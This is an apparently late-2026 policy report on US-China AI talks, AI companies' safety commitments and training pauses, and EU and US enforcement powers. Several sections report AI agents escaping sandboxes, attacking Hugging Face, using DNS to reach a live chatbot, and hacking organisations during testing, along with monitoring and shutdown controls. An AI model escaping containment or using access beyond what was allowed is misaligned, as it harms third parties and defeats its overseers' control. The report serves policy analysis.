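### The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had reached a new agreement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing it in several ways that amount to different rules.

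He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no major military operation should be launched "without a human being involved". Under the first version, a person would have to take part whenever an AI system chose a target or fired at an incoming missile. Under the last, a general could approve an offensive and let AI choose thousands of targets during it. Most practical disputes about autonomous weapons concern these smaller decisions about targeting and firing.

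"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", which Biden and Xi used in 2024. An officer who has a few seconds to approve each target on a computer's list is involved in the decision but hardly controls it. The Shenzhen understanding would therefore cover many more weapons than the 2024 statement but might require less of the people who use them. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

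Whichever version the leaders meant, it is another restriction on use, and a country could comply with it while building the most capable military AI in the world. Bessent said that the understanding had nothing to do with competition between the two countries. In the same interview, he argued that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He is very unlikely to have said both if he thought Trump had accepted a limit on capabilities.

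China's published accounts of the meeting do not confirm the understanding. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, but it reports no agreement about military decisions. Xinhua's fuller Chinese-language account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), says Trump named "super intelligence" as a field for closer cooperation, along with agriculture and energy, but does not mention military decisions either.

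Xi may well have agreed in conversation to what Bessent described, since it fits his remarks about human control. But there are reasons not to treat it as a Chinese commitment yet. Both governments recorded the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but China has not published this understanding. In September 2026, the White House announced an agreed name for AI, but China did not use it in its own text a day later. *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (Ordoñez, 2026) reports that Trump offered few concrete results from his trip at a press conference on the day of Bessent's interview. If an American official accused China of breaking the understanding, China could reply that it had never published one.

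### Human control, regulation and chips

The two leaders describe their aims for AI very differently. At the White House in September, Xi spoke of a responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control". Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Earlier that month he had told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins." In Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

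Trump's officials have taken a similar position. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, supported the new dialogue in September but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and he rejected what he called "a globalist scheme of control". A treaty that capped training compute would almost certainly fit that description.

Xi's language could more easily support a limit, because a government could argue that nobody should build a system that humans could not control. But in the published accounts of the September and November meetings, he called for communication, coordination and good management, and did not make that argument or propose a threshold or a ban. The leaders differ more in what they say about regulation than in what they have asked each other to do.

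The United States is also trying to restrain China's AI industry without China's consent. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200, which he called a second-tier chip, remained the most advanced that China could buy under licence. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the leaders left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

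These controls may restrict what Chinese companies can build more than anything the two governments have agreed, but they place no such limit on American companies. They could also make a shared limit harder to negotiate. If the United States proposed a cap on training compute while withholding chips, China might suspect that the cap was meant to preserve the American lead. China could reasonably ask for relief from the controls in return, but the United States kept the controls out of the September talks.

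### The next meeting, in Miami

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Reuters expects them to discuss tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce. China could also use the meeting to confirm the Shenzhen understanding in its own words, and both governments could say who will answer the incident channel. A wider agreement on AI looks less likely, since the United States is hosting the summit and, as Stan reports, has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

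## What have AI companies promised, and have they kept their promises?

Since 2023, the leading AI companies have promised to test their models, guard them against theft and publish what they learn about the risks. In Seoul in May 2024, they also promised to stop work on a model in certain circumstances. They have kept many of the promises about testing and publication, though often late or only in part, and several companies have since weakened their promises to stop. OpenAI and Anthropic still paused some of their training in 2026, but each decided for itself when to stop and what would allow it to resume.

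### The promise to stop

Under the Seoul commitments, which AGORA reproduces, a company first sets thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. It assesses its models against those thresholds before release and, "as appropriate", during training, and explains which safeguards it will use to limit the risks. It may continue to develop or release a model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguards can achieve that, the company promises to abandon the model.

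This conditional limit is fairly strict as written because it covers development as well as release. But each company judges itself, so it can respond to an inconvenient result by raising the threshold or deciding that a new safeguard is good enough. The signatories also reserved the right to change their approach as the science develops, as long as they publicly explain why.

Other parts of the text make this harder to abuse. Companies must explain how they chose their thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable risk, and it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". If details are too sensitive to publish, companies should share them with trusted parties, including their home governments.

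The thresholds should also align with any relevant international agreements that those governments have joined. If states ever agreed on a danger threshold, the companies that signed would already have promised to respect it. So far the clause has had little effect, because the ministers who planned to look for thresholds in Seoul never agreed on any.

The UK government announced that the companies without a safety framework had also agreed to publish one before the Paris summit in February 2025.

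### What companies promised in Washington and New Delhi

The Seoul promise to stop went well beyond companies' earlier commitments to the White House. In July 2023, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, and nine more joined later. They promised to have people attack their models to find weaknesses (red-teaming) and to protect unreleased models from theft. They also promised to share information about risks, help users recognise AI-generated content, and report publicly on what their models can and cannot do. The Seoul signatories repeated nearly all of these commitments in their preamble.

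None of the eight commitments required a company to stop training a model. In *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, published before the Bletchley Park summit, the UK government treated readiness to pause development separately from the six practices that many companies had accepted in July 2023. That October, OpenAI (2023) reported on its progress and described a Preparedness Framework it was developing for more dangerous models.

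The promises companies made in New Delhi in February 2026 have little to do with dangerous capabilities. Under the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, they agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated findings about how people use their systems, according to Fortune (2026). IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* reports that these findings are meant to inform policy on jobs, skills and productivity. The participants included global companies and Indian developers such as Sarvam and BharatGen.

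They also agreed to test their models in more languages. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) welcomes this as the first commitment of its kind but notes that it is non-binding. The testing could have some safety value, since a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply with it in Hindi. But neither of the New Delhi promises limits how capable a company's models can be.

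### How a safety framework works

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on which abilities it considers dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares these frameworks. The frameworks usually include conditions for halting development, a timetable for testing, and a commitment to test in ways that do not underestimate a model's abilities.

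Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tracks a few kinds of dangerous ability, including help with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI's capacity to improve itself. For each, it defines a "High" threshold, at which a model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a "Critical" threshold, at which a model could create new routes. OpenAI tests its models to see whether any has reached a threshold.

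OpenAI may not release a model rated High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the associated risk. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI must also have such safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject these recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions.

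The framework faced a serious test on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI determined that a forthcoming model called Astra might have Critical hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then required monitoring whenever Astra used software tools and placed work on the model under its strictest security rules. Some training and evaluation already met those rules and continued. OpenAI paused a "significant number" of other workloads until engineers could move them to more secure systems.

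OpenAI's framework requires stronger safeguards once capabilities reach its highest threshold, "Critical", but it allows development to continue if the company considers those requirements met. A government that wanted to cap capabilities would therefore have to do more than copy that term into a treaty.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's newer procedures. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarises them in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model, because it does not yet think that alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend) can prevent harm by itself.

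Letting staff use a model raises the risk considerably, because the model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI also has outsiders test its most capable models before releasing them. The Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions at each stage, and the board committee again provides oversight.

OpenAI addresses its legal duties in California and the European Union in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The framework covers models that the company has released, but only some of the risks from models it uses internally. This gap is significant because the model mainly responsible for OpenAI's worst known incident, in July 2026, was a research model that the company did not intend to release.

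### Pausing alone

AI companies wrote their first safety frameworks when a pause was a distant possibility. As their models approached the thresholds in those frameworks, several companies rewrote the passages on pausing, usually to take competitors into account.

In its first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its safety measures. In October 2024 the company added that it might lower its required safeguards if a rival had crossed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. If it did so, it would publicly acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to regulate.

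Anthropic went further in February 2026 with version 3.0 of the policy, which dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. The new version separates the measures Anthropic will take regardless of what its rivals do from stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors were racing ahead.

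OpenAI's change was subtler. In a report for the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) stated that only models scoring "high" or below after mitigation "can continue to be developed", so work on a model that remained Critical despite its safeguards had to stop. The April 2025 framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. Both versions take safeguards into account, but the later one replaces a fixed score for stopping work with a standard that leaves more to the judgment of OpenAI's leaders.

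OpenAI's April 2025 framework also allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

In its first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, Google said it would pause development or deployment, or take other precautions, if a model reached a dangerous level before the safeguards were ready. In the February 2025 version, Google wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

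The companies have a reasonable argument for these clauses. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's unprotected model, one more company's refusal prevents little harm and may help the least careful developer take the lead. But every company can make the same argument. If a rival dropped its safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own to just above the rival's level, and other companies could then cite OpenAI to justify lowering theirs. A common rule would remove this excuse only if the companies believed it bound everyone.

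Reviewers for a safety index published in July found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic disputes that its position has changed in substance. It argued in August that it remained as committed as ever to scaling safely, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

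These revisions don't automatically break the Seoul commitments, which let a company change its approach if it explains why. But the signatories promised not to develop a model whose risks they cannot keep below their thresholds, and they made no exception for a rival's behaviour. A company that continued developing such a model because of a rival would break that promise, even though its own framework allowed it to continue.

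### How outsiders have scored the companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang and colleagues, is the most systematic study of those commitments, though it is now mainly of historical interest. It used a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments to score sixteen companies' public disclosures. The companies averaged 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. They did worst on protecting their models from theft, with an average of 17% and eleven companies scoring zero.

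A company that scored zero in that study disclosed nothing that earned a point, but it may still have taken steps to keep its commitments. Companies have good reasons to keep some details of their security private. But the commitments were supposed to reassure the public, and people get little reassurance if they can't tell a secretive company from a negligent one.

The best comparison for 2026 is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine companies. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, had experts grade the companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The scores use the American university scale, on which a C is worth 2.0 and an F is worth 0. The table gives the overall scores and those for the three areas closest to the companies' promises. "Existential safety" covers their plans for controlling systems that could match or surpass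 humans.

| Company | Signed in Seoul? | Overall grade and score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, as Google | C (2.01) | C | D | B- |
| Meta | Yes | D+ (1.32) | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | Yes, as Zhipu.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F | D |
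| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- (0.87) | D- | F | D |
| xAI | Yes | F (0.65) | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | No | F (0.47) | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | Yes | F (0.33) | F | F | D- |

The top three companies shared information reasonably well but prepared poorly for much more capable systems. Since the previous edition in winter 2025, OpenAI's grade had fallen from a C+, and xAI and DeepSeek had both fallen from a D to an F.

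Signing the Seoul commitments was a poor predictor of these grades. Mistral signed and came last, while Alibaba Cloud did not sign and scored almost the same as Z.ai, which did. The top-scoring companies were among the first to write safety frameworks, and Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs before the Seoul summit, so these frameworks are at most partly a result of the commitments.

The index measures the experts' opinion of a company's practices, not whether the company kept its promises. A company could score badly after keeping a weak promise, or well after breaking an ambitious one. The Future of Life Institute is also an advocate in this debate, and a different panel might have graded more generously. Strict grading would not explain the gap of more than two grade points between Anthropic and Mistral, since the same experts judged both.

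### Missing frameworks and late reports

The promise to publish a framework is the easiest to check. By February 2025, four more companies had joined the original sixteen Seoul signatories. At the end of that year, METR counted twelve companies that had published frontier safety policies, all of them signatories. The twelve included every leading American developer, but the other eight signatories were still not on METR's list ten months after the deadline.

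Elon Musk's company xAI published only a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months, but did not release it until August. In July, it launched Grok 4, then its most capable model, without the kind of safety report that its main competitors usually publish.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety documentation about three weeks later. A company representative told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that the documentation would come with general availability. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of violating the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them.

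OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report. It told TechCrunch that the model did not need one because it was "not a frontier model".

The Google and OpenAI cases are hard to call clear violations. The Seoul text calls for public reports on models' capabilities and limitations, but it sets no deadline and applies only to frontier models. A company can defend a late report by calling the release experimental, or a missing one by saying the model is not frontier, and nobody has the authority to rule on either defence. The timing matters because safety reports are most useful in the first weeks after a release, while outsiders are still finding out what a model can do.

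Companies have sometimes followed their frameworks when it was inconvenient. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone make biological weapons, so it applied the stricter safeguards that its policy prescribed for such a model. This is how a conditional limit should work when tests don't establish whether a model has crossed the threshold. However, the safeguards were ready, so Anthropic did not have to hold the model back.

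### OpenAI's summer pause

OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 are a harder test, because a company gives up far more by stopping work than by publishing a policy. Both followed failures of its sandboxes, the isolated computing environments in which it trains and tests models. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) describes how thousands of OpenAI's AI agents got out of a sandbox in July. Hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

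OpenAI immediately stopped its research models from working on tasks that let them run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It resumed some of this work fairly quickly under tighter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns high scores. Kahn dates this pause to late July, although OpenAI did not announce it until 18 August.

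OpenAI's announcement on pacing gives two reasons for slowing down: the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI was also still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run because it wanted to gather evidence from smaller runs first.

OpenAI wrote that the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimated that monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing cost of the work being monitored. A company that cared only about speed probably would not have accepted this, but after such a public failure OpenAI also had to consider its reputation and customers.

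OpenAI described the pause as its own decision but did not name the person or committee that made it. Under its framework, the Safety Advisory Group would advise and the company's leaders would decide. OpenAI also promised to extend the framework. Axios noted that most of it dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical.

The framework worked late as a conditional limit, because OpenAI tightened its safeguards only after its agents had attacked another company. The model chiefly responsible was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, published their own investigations of the incident, so the public did not have to rely entirely on OpenAI's account.

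### The second pause

The new controls failed within five weeks. On 20 September, OpenAI was training an agent on a search task in which it was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. The agent found that it could still use DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. This did far less damage than the July attack, but it undermined OpenAI's argument that the training was safe. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's report: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet".

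A safety case is a structured, evidence-backed argument that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. OpenAI stopped the run after the safety case's central assumption proved false. According to IANS, it "subsequently" decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It would resume after confirming that it had closed the gap and after further red-teaming.

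OpenAI's November account dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October, or eleven days. The full pause was probably shorter, because the company stopped the affected run first and decided on the wider pause later. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported the wider decision on 26 September.

| | Summer pause | Autumn pause |
|---|---|---|
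| Cause | The attack on Hugging Face and signs that Astra might be Critical | An agent's access to a public chatbot during training |
| What OpenAI stopped | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models |
| How long | Two weeks, beginning in late July | 20 September to 1 October |
| Who decided | OpenAI, which did not name the decision-maker | OpenAI, which did not name the decision-maker |
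| What continued or stayed on hold | Smaller runs continued, but the largest planned run stayed on hold | Work outside the most capable models could continue |

OpenAI's response on 20 September also did not meet a standard it had set in August. Its teams were supposed to pause any activity that triggered a highest-priority alert unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system flagged the agent within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run. Unauthorised internet access should have counted as a highest-priority alert. If it did, staff were slow to act on a timely alert.

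OpenAI now trains its frontier models without an internet connection and has since added two independent barriers against the route the agent used. It has also tried to make stopping a model depend less on individual teams. A central "Control Room" can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researchers didn't build a stop function into their own programs. The models also stop if the Control Room fails.

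These tools are useful for any future limit, because a promise to halt a training run means little if nobody can halt it quickly. But OpenAI still decides when to use them. According to Condon, the company told reporters that it would resume "only when we are confident" in the additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September while the pause was still in force, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It admitted that such documents could not yet match the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power. Earlier that month, Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) set out OpenAI's support for mandatory national safety rules.

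OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. Kahn reports that Transluce, working independently, had already found evidence in September that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on the same weekend as the chatbot incident. OpenAI did not respond to questions about it.

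### Anthropic's pause and delay

When OpenAI announced its first pause, Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios. Two weeks later, Anthropic paused some of its own reinforcement learning. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic's agents had also taken unauthorised actions on the internet during testing.

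Anthropic then slowed down without an incident forcing it to, which neither company had done in the summer. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay about the decision by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft.

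Nine months after dropping its promise to pause alone, Anthropic delayed alone anyway. A company can evidently restrain itself without a written promise, at least for a few weeks. But a rival government or company could not have relied on the delay in advance, and has no way to extend it.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By that measure, a company that stopped for half a year could lose its place at the frontier. OpenAI's pauses totaled less than four weeks, so neither company has yet shown what it would do if its safeguards took much longer to fix. Anthropic's delay is due to end in January, when the company will judge for itself whether it has met its new standard.

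## Who can force a developer or a state to comply?

Governments can compel companies within their reach, but nobody can yet compel a state to restrain its own AI development. The European Union and the United States both used their power over companies in 2026. The European Commission can demand access to a model and have it taken off the European market, and in June the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models for almost three weeks. Both powers concern who may use or buy a model, and a company subject to them can keep training.

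### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI and human rights for signature in September 2024. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) contains the full text. Each party must ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must also have measures to identify, assess and reduce the risks, and must require testing before a system's first use "where appropriate".

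The treaty comes closest to a prohibition where it requires parties to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on certain uses of AI. A party that makes the assessment and decides against a ban has complied. Even a party that decided in favour would only be restricting how AI is used.

The treaty's exceptions remove much of what a capability limit would have to cover. The treaty does not apply to national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This last exception would usually cover a frontier model in a company's laboratory, but probably not an agent that broke out of a test and stole people's medical records.

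Parties can also choose whether to apply the treaty's principles directly to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway has chosen to apply the principles directly and Ukraine has chosen other measures, while the EU will rely on its own AI Act.

The treaty requires each party to set up an independent domestic body to oversee compliance. It also creates a Conference of the Parties, where governments discuss problems, make recommendations and help settle disputes amicably. Each party reports to the conference within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference has no inspectors and cannot impose penalties, and any party can leave the treaty with a little over three months' notice.

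Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, quoted in SecurityWeek, doubts that the treaty's principles can be enforced because they are so broad and "fraught with caveats." Her criticism is fair if the treaty is meant to restrain developers, but human-rights treaties often start with general principles and rely on national courts to enforce them.

The treaty does not yet bind anyone. To enter into force, it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU, which the Council of Europe announced on 15 May. The United States signed in 2024 but has not ratified, and China has not signed. Even if four more parties ratified in December, the treaty would not enter into force until 1 April 2027.

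### What the EU can do to a model

The AI Act already applies in 27 countries, and the EU's Court of Justice can fine a member state that fails to apply EU law. The Act is therefore the closest existing thing to an enforceable international AI rule. But it is a poor template for a treaty between rivals, because the member states gave the EU these powers over decades and for reasons other than regulating AI. The Act also excludes military and national security uses.

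The EU AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. On Heim and Koessler's figures, that is about a thousand Nvidia A100 chips running for a year. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if its abilities or impact are equivalent, and it can change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

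A company that crosses the threshold must meet the testing, reporting and risk-reduction duties described earlier, but it needs no permit to continue. The number is therefore a reporting threshold, though a treaty could use the same number as a cap.

The Commission's AI Office supervises these models. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the office can first require a company to hand over documents, such as technical records and model reports. If those are not enough, or if the EU's panel of independent experts raises an alert about a systemic risk, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. The company must give them access, which may include the source code.

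As a last step, the Commission may ask a company to reduce a risk, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model" (*Article 93*, Commission's edition). It may first open a structured dialogue, and if the company offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding.

A company that refuses an EU request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. A company can also be fined for refusing to provide information or allow an evaluation (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

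Article 93 of the EU AI Act goes well beyond the companies' own safety frameworks, because an outsider, the European Commission, judges whether a model is too risky. But the article sets no capability threshold at which the Commission must act, which a conditional limit would need. The Commission may request a withdrawal "where necessary and appropriate", so it can respond to a danger nobody foresaw, but it can also choose to do nothing.

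### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The delay mattered because the AI Office could only ask for access in the meantime. Stan reports that the EU spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also asked companies with systemic-risk models about their extra duties.

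On 11 September, a European Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that "in extreme cases" the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. By then, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that its own models had hacked into three organisations during testing. Cornelißen (2026) observes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had never before publicly linked a possible recall to specific incidents.

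In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the AI Office had sent requests covering security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents, which the office found insufficient.

These requests may test how far the law reaches. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". OpenAI did not intend to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) therefore raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from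 a test.

The Commission can argue that the AI Act applies to models before their release. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control among the risks that companies must address, and companies must notify the Commission of a large model while they are still developing it. This argument is stronger for a model intended for the market than for one that will never be released. If the Act is read to cover only models placed on the market, a company could keep its most dangerous system for its own use and have very few obligations to the AI Office.

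Staffing is another constraint. Christoph describes the unit for systemic-risk models as small, and cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain recommending at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the EU was expanding the office. The European Commission still calls technical dialogue with companies its "first tool of choice", and the enforcement steps it has announced so far are requests for information.

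Even a well-staffed office would have power over companies only if they wanted to sell in Europe. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and the Commission cannot send officials into a data centre in Texas or switch off a training run there. A company could avoid a market restriction by leaving Europe, but it would lose a very large number of customers. American pressure could also influence the Commission, and Stan mentions the threat of US tariffs.

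### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European threshold. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model at release, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which many other rules do not cover.

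California's SB 53 requires disclosure but gives no official the power to block a model. Unusually, it allows the state to fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow its own published framework. If a developer promises in its framework to pause, that promise therefore has some legal force in California, though it would be purely voluntary elsewhere. But the fine is trivial compared with the cost of a frontier training run, and a company may rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

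New York came closer to a conditional limit. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act with a clause forbidding developers to release a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's SB 53, and the amendments removed the ban. The amended law takes effect in January 2027. Like SB 53, it does not let the state stop a release, but it requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

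### How Washington took two models off the market

The federal government had no such law when Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 inviting companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to thirty days before release. The Al Habtoor Research Centre notes that the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing. Just Security argued that the order could not lawfully have required licensing, because it cited no statute allowing that and Congress had passed no new one.

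On 12 June the Commerce Department instead used its export-control powers to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The public one was Claude Fable 5, a version of Anthropic's Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable. American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, and a company that serves millions of people online can't easily check each customer's nationality. This is probably why Americans lost access to the model too. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July.

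Two weeks after the Anthropic case, OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organisations the government had vetted. According to RANE (2026), OpenAI objected to this becoming "the long-term default" but thought cooperating was the best way to reach a wider release.

Several analysts concluded that the United States now in effect licenses frontier models. The Foundation for American Innovation argued this in June 2026 in *What Should Be Done*. The Center for American Progress reached the same conclusion in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and Lawfare did in October in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The first two organisations are on different sides of American politics, which makes their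 agreement more persuasive.

A licensing system normally has published criteria, but the US administration has published none. The Center for American Progress says the administration reportedly completed its framework for frontier models in early August but declined to publish it. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a policy of intervening in individual companies without clear rules. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the action against Anthropic had less to do with danger than with a long feud over the military use of its models. Anthropic itself has argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, so it objects more to how the government used this power than to the power itself.

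Whatever the motive behind them, these events show that a government can have a frontier model withdrawn within days if the developer is in its territory. If the United States joined a treaty limiting AI, it would have little trouble making American companies obey.

But the June actions were not an international limit, or even a national limit on capability. Anthropic kept the models and could keep training their successors. No other government had agreed to the restriction, could check it, or could have kept it in place when Washington lifted it. The restriction would not have affected a Chinese company with an equally capable model, and RANE warns that such moves could help Chinese rivals sell competing models abroad. Foreign governments and businesses that had relied on Fable also learned that Washington could cut them off, which gives them a reason to want their own models.

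The table compares who holds each power.

| Rule | Who may inspect | Who may punish | Who may stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention (not in force) | National oversight bodies, but no international inspectors | National authorities only | Nobody under the treaty itself |
| EU AI Act | The AI Office, including access to the model and its source code | The Commission, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | The Commission, within the EU market |
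| California's SB 53 | Nobody, as developers file their own reports | The state's attorney general, up to $1 million per violation | Nobody |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A new state office reviews what developers file | The state's attorney general, up to $3 million per violation | Nobody |
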